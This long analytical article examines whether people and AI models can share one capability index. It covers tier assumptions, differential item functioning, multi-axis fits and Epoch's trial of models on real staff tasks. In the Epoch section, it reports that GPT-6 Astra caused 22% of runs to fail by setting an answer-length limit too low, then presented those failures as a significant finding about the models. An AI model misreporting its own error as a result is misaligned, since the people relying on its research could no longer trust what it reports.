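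The Lab blames missing data. Nobody has recorded how average people do on the hardest benchmarks, and few researchers have given easy tests to experts. If specialists took ARC-AGI, they would probably beat the crowd workers there as well. The one direct comparison supports this. A group of science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 164 on the index. The Lab put these graduates in a separate committee tier, so their score did not count toward the Skilled Generalist's.

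To test the explanation, the Lab filled in some of the missing human scores with its own estimates and reran the analysis on all the benchmarks. Most of the expert tiers moved back above the Average Human, although the Average Human still came out higher than it should. The Lab thinks more real data would probably solve the rest of the problem.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the added scores were guesses about how each group would do, and anyone guessing would expect experts to do better. The result shows that missing scores are enough to produce the anomaly, but it adds no information about people.

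Real data would probably restore the order of the human tiers. If both groups had taken every benchmark, and experts did at least as well as average people on each one, nothing in the data would lead the fit to place experts lower. But complete data wouldn't settle where people stand relative to models. Crowd workers would still be level with LLaMA-7B on one test and with GPT-5 on another, because what is hard for people and what is hard for models don't always match.

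Selection also helps explain the sensible order in the main analysis. The Lab kept the benchmarks on which it judged difficulty to be reasonably well aligned for people and models. That choice is defensible for a scale of technical skill, but it means that the five positions describe people only on the kind of test where AI models tend to be strong, and do not reflect an average person's advantage in common sense.

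### The September refit

In September 2026, the Lab published ECI-H (H stands for human baselines), a new one-axis version based on Epoch's Bayesian method, with the same two models as anchors. The benchmark collection is larger, but the one-axis fit again leaves out eight benchmarks that are easy for people. ECI-H also scores each reasoning setting of a model separately, whereas Epoch publishes one figure per model.

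There are now nine human tiers, up from five. Two of the new tiers are committees of Average Humans and committees of Skilled Generalists, which in March had scores only on benchmarks excluded from the one-axis fit. The other two are groups of high-school students from a training programme for mathematics competitions. Across all benchmarks, including the excluded ones, the number of human scores grew from 23 to 52.

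| Human tier | Scores in March | Scores in September |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 7 | 12 |
| Skilled Generalist | 4 | 11 |
| Domain Expert | 3 | 13 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2 | 3 |
| Top Performer | 2 | 2 |
| All other tiers | 5 | 11 |

The Domain Expert tier gained the most, but 11 of its 13 scores come from biology and chemistry tests, some of which overlap. GPQA Diamond, for example, appears once as a whole and again as separate biology and chemistry sections. The tier now describes biologists and chemists much better than it describes lawyers or engineers. Its scores range from 38% on a test about laboratory protocols to 90% on MATH. The people who scored 38% had a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience, so "expert" doesn't mean the same thing in every row.

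The Lab moved three scores to different tiers without any new testing. The 89.8% on MMLU was a Domain Expert result in March, but the benchmark's creators had based their estimate on the 95th percentile of student results, so the Lab moved it to a tier for top high-school performers. The science and engineering graduates' 98% on ARC-AGI moved from the Committee of Skilled Generalists to the Skilled Generalist. The Olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH moved from Top Performer to Domain Expert. The Top Performer tier now consists of the GeoBench champion and the best human rater on BIG-Bench Hard, who scored 94.4%.

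The most important change is that the new fit requires Domain Experts to be at least as capable as Skilled Generalists, and every committee to be at least as capable as its members. It imposes no order where none is obvious, such as between a Top Performer and a committee of experts. This is a reasonable way to add information that the scores lack, but it makes the order of the tiers partly an assumption.

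The rule can widen the gaps between tiers, although it doesn't set their size. Suppose the estimated gap between two tiers, based on the scores alone, is 0, with a standard error of 5 index points. The software draws many plausible gaps, and the rule discards every draw in which the lower tier ranks higher. The remaining gaps average 4 points instead of 0. This affects tiers with little data most. The Committee of Skilled Generalists has only one score in the table, from the common-sense benchmark PIQA. If PIQA is among the excluded benchmarks, the committee's position in the one-axis fit comes almost entirely from the rule.

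The Lab questions whether people and AI models belong on a single axis, and its main September result is a model with four axes.

### Expert level and expert work

In the discussion of the March study, a reader asked why experts still have jobs if the best models passed the Domain Expert in 2025, and pointed out that even average people are still employable. The reader thought the tier names hid the real finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

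Domenech, a research fellow at the Lab, replied that reaching a tier doesn't mean that models can replace the people in it. Domenech cited the study's warning that benchmarks are simplified stand-ins for professional competence and deliberately leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as ambiguity, social context, judgment under uncertainty and long stretches of revision. The Lab thinks the results show that models can solve more and more of the well-defined technical problems that experts solve.

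The scale itself offers a way to see the difference. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts its time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula gives the length of task, in minutes of human working time, that a model completes with a probability of 50%:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This conversion gives a task length of about three hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65 in the original fit, and three minutes for the Skilled Generalist, which scores 1.54. But the Skilled Generalist tier includes computer science students, who can finish programming tasks that take longer than three minutes. Domain Experts would get two hours, although their work often involves projects that last for months. The slightly different units of the two fits can't explain such a large mismatch. The relationship between test scores and long tasks holds among AI models but not people,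 so a model that matches experts on the index may be far behind them on a long project.

Epoch has tested this more directly by giving AI models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

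Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Both score well above GPT-5 on the index, and GPT-5 already outscored the Domain Expert in the March study.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it was given many examples. An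 Epoch designer had made a simple one.

Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. Someone has to find and correct the mistakes, which takes up part of the time the model saves. Benchmarks don't measure this time, because a model that answers 65% of the questions correctly gets credit for all of its correct answers, whether or not anyone could tell which ones to trust.

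Hong's follow-up with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, had the same outcome.

These tests cover a few tasks at one research organisation, and they don't place Epoch's staff on the index. They may also make the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score could stay well below 100% while models take over more of the work.

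## Do people and models find the same questions hard?

People and language models agree only modestly about which questions are hard, according to the few studies that have answers to individual questions from both. Correlations are highest in reading comprehension, and there are some clear reversals. This affects the human tiers' positions, because the difficulties and slopes used to place them come almost entirely from models' scores. As a result, tests that people find easy put the Average Human above the experts.

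### Two tests that one axis can't fit

Suppose a group of people and a group of models take a visual puzzle test and a chemistry test, with these invented scores:

| | Visual puzzles | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 20% |
| Models | 20% | 90% |

On a single scale, the group with the higher capability should score higher on every test. The people scored higher than the models on the puzzles but lower on the chemistry test, so no pair of positions on the scale fits both results.

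A least-squares program would still return an answer. If both tests must have the same slope, the best fit puts the two groups at the same point and predicts a score of 55% for everyone on both tests, which is 35 percentage points off in all four cells. If the slopes can differ, the program can get a better fit by matching one test exactly and giving the other a slope near zero. It can match the puzzles, which puts people above models, or chemistry, which puts models above people. The two solutions fit equally well, so we can't tell from these scores which group is more capable. In a real table, the other benchmarks would determine which solution fits better, and most of their scores come from models.

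Measurement invariance is missing here. It is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Psychometricians check for it one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Experts doing better than novices on a chemistry question is not a sign of DIF, because experts know more chemistry. But if a person and a model had the same overall ability, and the person had a 70% chance of getting a question right while the model had a 40% chance, that would be a sign of DIF.

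The order of difficulty can change without violating the two-parameter formula. WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for a model at 140 on the index and harder for a model at 150, because the two benchmarks have different slopes. The formula doesn't allow one group to be better than the other on one item and worse on a different item, as in the table. The Rasch model is stricter, because with equal slopes the order of difficulty has to be the same for everyone.

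Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and that the same is true of AI models on benchmarks. Each population may therefore have a reasonable axis of its own, but the two axes need not be the same.

### Telling DIF from a difference in ability

To look for DIF, an analyst has to use some items to decide which test-takers are equally able before checking the others. Suppose the analyst estimates the difficulty of four questions separately for people and for models, setting each group's average ability to zero:

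| Question | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The simplest explanation is that these people are one unit less able than the models, which makes every question look one unit harder for them. Question 4 is a further three units harder for them, and this extra difficulty is DIF. The first three questions serve as the anchor here. If the analyst had used question 4 as the anchor instead, the people would seem four units less able, and the other three questions would seem to favour people.

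DIF is therefore always relative to an anchor. If tiredness or a confusing screen made every question one unit harder for people, no analysis of the answers could distinguish that from lower ability.

Takayama and Shimizu show how easily a common scale can hide a failure of invariance. Their method combines models that report a probability for the correct option with models that have only right or wrong answers. The formula treats a right-or-wrong respondent as a number of correct answers out of a number of attempts. A group of people could be entered the same way, as 60 correct answers from 100 people, and the program would give the group a position whether or not invariance held. Takayama and Shimizu therefore separate three issues: whether the two kinds of data can go into one calculation, whether combining them improves precision, and whether the measurement assumptions are right. Their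 data include no people, and they warn that covering more test-takers doesn't by itself make the measurements equivalent.

### How closely do the difficulties agree?

The most direct comparison is *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025), which tested 18 openly available models on two sets of four-option questions that students had already answered. One set had 549 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a United States school assessment, with 252 on reading, 204 on history and 93 on economics. The other had 504 Cambridge reading questions for English learners.

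For each question, the researchers recorded the probability a model assigned to the correct letter, averaged over four orderings of the options. They then correlated these probabilities with the share of students who answered correctly. If people and models find the same questions hard, the correlation should be high.

Agreement was highest on Cambridge reading questions at B1, an intermediate level of English. Correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model, so students' success rates explained between 10% and 31% of the variation in a model's probabilities. In the American tests, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history, and the results varied considerably between grades. On some fourth-grade history questions, models' confidence correlated negatively with the success rates expected from average students, meaning models were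 more confident on questions children found harder.

These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to make its answers as similar as possible to the students'. They used the same questions for this adjustment and for the comparison.

Even one student's answers wouldn't closely match the class average. Suppose the success rates on a test average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even with perfect invariance, an average student's right and wrong answers would correlate with those rates at only about 0.4, because a single answer is partly luck. That makes a correlation of 0.56 look less bad. But the models supplied probabilities, which remove most of the luck, so luck can't explain all of the disagreement. It certainly can't explain the negative correlations.

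Larger models didn't agree with students more closely, at least between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that greater scale and reasoning power didn't reliably improve models' predictions of how hard questions would be for students. The models' predictions agreed more with each other than with the students' real results. Predicting difficulty is a different task from answering the question, so this is only indirect evidence about DIF. Still, a shared error among models would be a problem for the index, because hundreds of models that agree with each other would outweigh a handful of human groups.

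Results from other school tests are mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which models answered questions in place of students. The order of difficulty is often similar for models and students, but the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests. The review cites a Brazilian study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a national exam with 1,031 questions. Underestimating every question's difficulty by the same amount would be harmless, since the fit would treat it as higher ability. The review also warns of a more serious problem. If nearly all the models answer the easy questions correctly, the range of estimated difficulties shrinks. Two human groups who took different tests could then seem closer in ability than they are.

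Even less is known about slopes, which measure how well questions separate strong students from weak ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a study of reading tests, notes that a hard question doesn't necessarily have a steep slope, and that researchers have seldom checked whether models can estimate slopes. For measuring the range of human ability, a question's slope matters at least as much as its difficulty, because difficulty cancels out if two groups take the same test.

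People and models clearly share some causes of difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, found that puzzles with familiar answers were easier for both. Most other features of the puzzles had little to do with accuracy.

### Quiz players and AI systems

School tests show whether people and models find the same questions hard, but they show little about which kinds of questions favour people. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared 155 experienced players with about 70 AI systems on quiz questions, using over 300,000 responses. The AI systems included language models and programs that search Wikipedia.

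The questions come from Quizbowl, a game in which each question is a series of clues that get easier. A typical question has five clues. The researchers treated the first clue as one item, the first two clues together as another, and so on, which gave them 3,042 items.

Their statistical model, CAIMIRA, gives each test-taker several skills instead of one capability. Each item has a difficulty for each skill and a set of weights that add up to one:

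P(correct) = logistic(sum over skills of weight × (skill − difficulty))

Suppose an item depends 80% on history and 20% on science. A player who is two units above its history difficulty and one unit below its science difficulty has a total of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of a right answer. A program estimates the weights and difficulties from the text of the question, so it can also handle new questions. Predictions stopped improving noticeably beyond five skills, which the researchers then named by looking at the items:

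| Skill | Typical questions | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Indirect clues, often about fictional characters, with no names given | People, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo |
| History and events | Connections between people, places and events | Large language models, often ahead of people |
| Scientific facts | Concepts from a scientific field | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Well-known facts about authors, composers and leaders | Relatively easy questions |
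| Complex semantics | Popular events described in intricate sentences | Search programs |

Even among questions in the same format from one quiz game, people were ahead of the best language models on abductive recall and often behind them on history. A single capability scale can't fit this pattern.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined them into teams. Only five of the 20 human test-takers were individuals, and the rest were groups of 5, 10 or 15 players whose answer was usually the majority's. GPT-4 Turbo did match individual players on some difficult abductive questions. The researchers also assumed that a player who answered correctly after two clues would have done so after three, which makes the human record more consistent than real play.

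The questions had been public since 2011, so models may have seen some in training. That would also be DIF, since a memorised question is easier for a model than for an equally able person who has never seen it. The results can't separate memory from reasoning, but the single axis doesn't fit under either explanation. The results also describe the models of 2024, and today's models may well have overtaken people on abductive recall. If the best models now do better than these players on all five skills, the reversal between them has disappeared, but the reversal for weaker models remains.

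### Catching a chatbot by its mistakes

Some researchers study the same differences to detect students who use chatbots to cheat. The total score is little help, because a good student can get the same total as a chatbot. The researchers instead use person-fit statistics, which depend on which questions the test-taker got right.

Two test-takers each get two answers right on a five-question Rasch test with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. One solves the two easiest questions and the other solves the two hardest. Under the Rasch model, the first pattern is exp(6), or about 400, times as likely as the second, whatever the test-takers' ability. The second test-taker therefore fits the model poorly, and an examiner might question how they got their answers.

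*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) proposes a method for telling the two apart on multiple-choice tests. Florida State University reports that Rasch analysis can detect ChatGPT's answers in multiple-choice chemistry exams. Kenneth Hanson, who teaches there, had been using Rasch analysis since 2017 to assess the exams' quality.

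Successful detection is evidence against invariance. If the same questions were hard for chatbots and students, a chatbot's mistakes would look like those of a student with the same total score, and the method couldn't tell them apart. The method also doesn't work when a chatbot answers everything correctly, because a perfect score has no pattern of mistakes. DIF can therefore go undetected when a strong model takes an easy exam, even if question difficulty differs between the model and people.

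Poor fit doesn't always separate people from models. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and model-generated records on seven-item scales of computer and mobile-device skills, using infit, a person-fit statistic with an expected value of about 1. A value below 0.70 means that the answers are more regular than the statistical model predicts. On the computer scale, 38% of human records and 43% of model records were below 0.70, a small difference. On the mobile-device scale, 37% of human records and 53% of model records were. The statistic is crude with only seven items per record.

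*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) tests for DIF directly by comparing students with six chatbots on a chemistry diagnostic test and a university entrance exam. This identifies the questions on which the groups diverge, which is more useful for repairing a test than a statistic for each test-taker. However, six chatbots are a very small group, and as Takayama and Shimizu point out, asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add independent test-takers.

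### Questions that are easy for people

The index's hardest benchmarks give little information about failures on simple tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people should be able to answer without special knowledge. The tasks include counting how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

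The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the same five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

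A one-axis scale would predict a score higher than 97%. Suppose average people stood at 110 on the Epoch index and would score 95% on these prompts, and that the exam had a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, 0.08 logits per point. A model at 160 would be 4 logits above the people and should miss about one prompt in 1,000. The best models missed 20 to 40 in 1,000. The human figures are invented, but moderate changes to them would still leave a large shortfall.

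Careless slips could explain part of it. The logistic curve assumes that a sufficiently capable test-taker almost never fails, but people and models both sometimes make mistakes on easy questions. Part of the drop under repetition is also arithmetic, since anyone who is right 97% of the time on independent attempts gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. To compare reliability fairly, people would have to repeat the test under the same conditions. But random slips wouldn't explain why extra reasoning helps so much less with pictures than with text, which suggests a specific weakness in vision.

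Kelly and colleagues also selected the prompts in a way that favours people. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore shows that some questions are easy for people and unexpectedly hard for strong models, but not how common such questions are.

### Do models agree with each other?

If invariance fails among models, it is hard to assume that it holds between models and people. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested what happens when only the language of a question changes. They gave 102 models school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models questions from a translated version of MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted each language separately and compared the results.

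The average correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings was 0.50 in mathematics and 0.52 on MMLU. In mathematics, it was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. The average correlation between slopes was only about 0.10.

To find the questions responsible, Dhar and colleagues anchored the comparison on the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, they traced the disagreement to DIF in particular questions rather than to the language as a whole. This is a different kind of invariance from the one human tiers need, because the test-takers stayed the same and the wording changed. Even so, if translation can change a question's difficulty this much, the difficulty estimated from models is not a fixed property that automatically applies to people.

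Question rankings were more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical in every language. This mildly supports using technical tests.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how 1,348 models answered the same 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions. Two versions of Llama 3 70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better on adjective order and Smaug was better on logical deduction. The two-parameter model can't represent this, because it gives the more capable AI model a better chance on every question.

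Luo and colleagues instead place models and questions on a map, where a greater distance between a model and a question means a lower chance of a right answer. Neighbouring questions often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". In one task about editing names, two versions of Mistral 7B had almost the same score, but one did about 30 points better when the answer was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of tendencies to favour particular answers, two models whose totals differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

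This is partly a problem of test design. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, the pattern was stronger when evaluators scored the option's letter than when they scored its text. People may prefer a different letter or none, so the same percentage score may reflect different abilities in a group of people and in a model.

### Are technical benchmarks invariant enough?

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab can reasonably reply that its one-axis scale filters out the benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for models. The remaining tests are mostly technical. Nearly all people and models may find the same ones harder, and quirks of individual questions may cancel out across a whole benchmark.

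In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, models that did better on the other problems also tended to do better on each individual problem. Among the 177 problems on which six models' scores differed, the median correlation between scores on a problem and scores on the rest was 0.36, and most correlations were positive. GPT-6 Astra ranked first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 random resamples of the problems.

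Agreement is weaker in software engineering. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven models on about 100 programming tasks. The scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points, with Claude ahead on 8 and GPT ahead on 6. These differences largely cancel out in the total, so the benchmark can still place both models sensibly. But a human group that shares neither model's strengths might score quite differently depending on which tasks the test contains.

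Neither study compares people with models. The human-model correlations cover reading, history and economics, not technical problems, so the highest agreement so far is in a field that the Lab's technical scale hardly covers.

The filter can also introduce a bias. Suppose five tests favour people by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 units relative to a common scale, where negative numbers favour models. The average is zero, so together the tests place people correctly. If an analyst removes only the +2 test, the remaining four average −0.5 and place people half a unit too low. To avoid this, the analyst would have to look equally hard for tests that favour models, such as those that reward memorising large numbers of facts.

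The Lab's original human scores are too few to establish whether people and models find the same questions hard. Estimating five human positions uses up five of the 14 scores, leaving at most nine to check whether the positions fit. Two of the scores are for different groups of experts on the same benchmark, so comparing them can't show whether different benchmarks agree.

A proper test would give the same technical questions to novices, experts and a wide range of models, and record every answer. An analyst would estimate the difficulties and slopes separately for people and models, use an anchor to align the two sets of estimates, and look for differential item functioning (DIF). With 100 people and 100 reasonably independent models, the analysis could detect a shift of about 0.6 logits on a question of medium difficulty, which is the difference between a 50% and a 65% chance of success.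 With smaller groups, it would detect only the largest shifts.

Competition mathematics is a practical place to start. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) takes 500 problems from each of two collections that already include human difficulty data, and estimates how hard the problems are for eight models as a group. If the estimates used one right-or-wrong answer from each model, the standard error for a single problem of medium difficulty would be about 0.7 logits. That noise would lower the correlation between human and model difficulty even if both groups found exactly the same problems hard.

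The decisive check is whether the human range, the distance between novices and experts, is the same with difficulties and slopes estimated from people as with those estimated from models. The analyst should then repeat the comparison on benchmarks that were not used to choose the filter. How close the two distances must be depends on the claim. If mathematics seems to have a range of 50 index points and chemistry one of 30, an error of 5 points in each would still leave mathematics with the wider range. If the ranges are 35 and 30, the same error could reverse the order.

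## Do several axes place people better than one?

Four axes fit the combined scores of people and AI models much better than one. They can also represent people who beat models at visual puzzles but lose to them in chemistry. It is much less certain that they place people correctly, because in the most detailed attempt so far, specialists have no scores on the main benchmarks behind three of the four axes. Their positions on those three axes therefore depend heavily on assumptions.

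### How many dimensions do models' scores have?

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Two early studies applied it to language models and got different results.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, expected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests to reflect four abilities that psychologists also find in people: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. A statistical model with these four factors failed because it implied negative variances, which are impossible. A better-fitting one had a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests. The tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average,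 compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Comprehension and language modelling each explained about a third of the variance, and reasoning explained 17%. With so few models the fit was poor, but a separate Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting the next word, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

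The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement, because a factor can only show up if several of the tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-word prediction, and Ilić and Gignac included none.

Later studies often find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Some of this dominance arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, but 77% after subtracting the trend over time. This dominance may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024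 onwards, although the later group contained only four models.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only just larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weight to computer-use tests and negative weight to tests of video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models.

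Claude's relative weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still score above their general level in software, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of it in mathematics.

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability that raises all their scores, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Burnham thinks the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the second explanation. If the second explanation is right, there is little reason to expect the same general factor in people, since chemists aren't usually also trained in law, programming and geography.

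None of these studies includes people, so they can't show how many axes a scale for people and models would need. Factor analysis ranks dimensions by how much of the variance they explain. If a table had 300 models and nine human groups, a dimension that separated people from models would explain very little of the variance. An analyst might discard it as noise, even though it would matter most for placing people.

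Subject labels are also a poor guide to the axes. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.68 for pairs in the same category and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. These figures come from few observations, but they provide no evidence that mathematics and coding benchmarks form separate axes.

### Scoring with a weighted sum

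In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab said it wanted to add axes for qualities such as fluid intelligence. These should help show that models don't exceed experts on every axis. The Lab's September model has four axes and uses all the benchmarks, including those excluded from its one-axis scale because people find them easy.

The model uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives each test-taker several capabilities instead of one. With C₁ to C₄ for the capabilities, a₁ to a₄ for how much a benchmark depends on each, d for the bar that the weighted capabilities must clear, and g for the guessing floor, the rule is:

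expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)))

With a single axis, this is the earlier three-parameter formula, and d is the slope times the difficulty. The Lab fixes each benchmark's guessing floor in advance and estimates everything else. The weights must be positive, so more of any skill never lowers a score. The noise follows a beta distribution, as in Epoch's Bayesian index.

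Suppose a four-option science test has a weight of 0.5 for puzzle skill and 1 for scientific knowledge, with a bar of 1. A group with puzzle skill of 2 and knowledge of 1 has a weighted sum of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, one unit above the bar. Its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 = 80%. A group with puzzle skill of 0 and knowledge of 2 has the same weighted sum, so it should also score 80%.

Two axes can fit the reversal that a single axis could not, in which people scored 90% on visual puzzles and 20% in chemistry while models scored 20% and 90%. If each test depends on only one skill, with a weight of 1, a bar of 0 and no guessing, people have a puzzle skill of 2.2 and a chemistry skill of −1.4, and models have the reverse. These positions fit the scores perfectly, but any four scores could be fitted this well because the analyst has four positions to adjust. Several axes are only informative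 if there are many more scores than positions.

### Can one skill make up for another?

The Lab's formula is compensatory, meaning that a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A non-compensatory formula requires all the skills at once. It calculates a separate chance of success for each skill and multiplies them:

P(correct) = logistic(C₁ − D₁) × logistic(C₂ − D₂)

If a group has capabilities of 2 and −2 on two skills, and a test has a difficulty of 0 on both, the two formulas give different predictions. With equal weights, the compensatory formula predicts 50%, because the strength offsets the weakness. The non-compensatory formula predicts 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. The lower prediction is more plausible for some human tests, because puzzle-solving talent, however great, can't substitute for knowing what a chemical reaction produces.

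The choice of formula matters more for people with uneven skills than for people who are average at everything. The Lab tried the non-compensatory formula, but the calculation didn't converge. A mixture of the two formulas converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used more suitable data, with answers to 1,040 planning questions marked right or wrong. Its best version was non-compensatory and had two skills: judging whether an action is possible and what it would change, and working out whether a goal can be reached. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first skill but hardly affected the second. Using two skills instead of one reduced the prediction error from 0.357 to 0.325 with the non-compensatory formula, but only to 0.353 with the compensatory one.

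That comparison is little evidence for or against the Lab's model. The compensatory version that Huang and colleagues tested gives both skills equal weight on every question, so it uses only their sum, a single number, and could hardly have done better than one axis. In the Lab's formula, the weights can differ between benchmarks, so its axes can't be reduced to a single sum.

### Two assumptions to get a stable answer

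The Lab's table is only 6% full, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four capabilities. Repeated runs of the program ended up with two different sets of axes, so the Lab added two assumptions.

The first assumption is the fixed human order from the one-axis refit, applied here to each of the four skills. Experts rank no lower than generalists, and committees no lower than their members. Domain Experts must also match the high-school students who qualified for a mathematics training programme, and Top Performers must match the best high-school students. The second assumption is that each release in a series of AI models, such as Claude Opus, will probably improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap. Strong evidence can override this second assumption.

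The Lab compared versions by estimating how well each would predict a missing score from the other scores. For each version, it summed the logarithms of the probability densities the version would assign to each score given the others. The table shows how far each version's total falls short of the final version's, with standard errors.

| Version | Shortfall in predictive score | Did all runs find the same axes? |
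|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | Yes |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 191 ± 14 | No, ten runs against two |
| Four axes, no assumptions | 107 ± 18 | No |
| Four axes, human order only | 109 ± 17 | No |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | Yes |

If the table had 3,000 scores, a difference of 1,000 would mean that the four-axis version gave the average missing score a density about 40% higher. One axis is clearly too few for this table. The Lab's comparison doesn't include two axes or five, so it doesn't show that four is the right number.

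The human order made no measurable difference to the predictions, with a shortfall of 109 compared with 107 for no assumptions. The improvement came only after the Lab added the assumption about model series. The table has just 52 human scores, too few to affect the total much, so this doesn't mean that the human order is wrong. Those scores also have little effect on the comparison between several axes and one, so the large advantage of several axes is mostly evidence about AI models.

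Predicting one missing score is also a fairly easy check here. The table contains overlapping tests, such as GPQA Diamond and its separate sections, and several reasoning settings of the same model. If one score is missing, closely related scores often remain, and a version with more axes can make fuller use of them. For people, a harder and more relevant check would be to remove all of a human tier's puzzle scores and predict them from its other results.

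### Where people stand on each axis

The Lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively. The positions in the table come from the majority of the Lab's runs as of late August 2026, before newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

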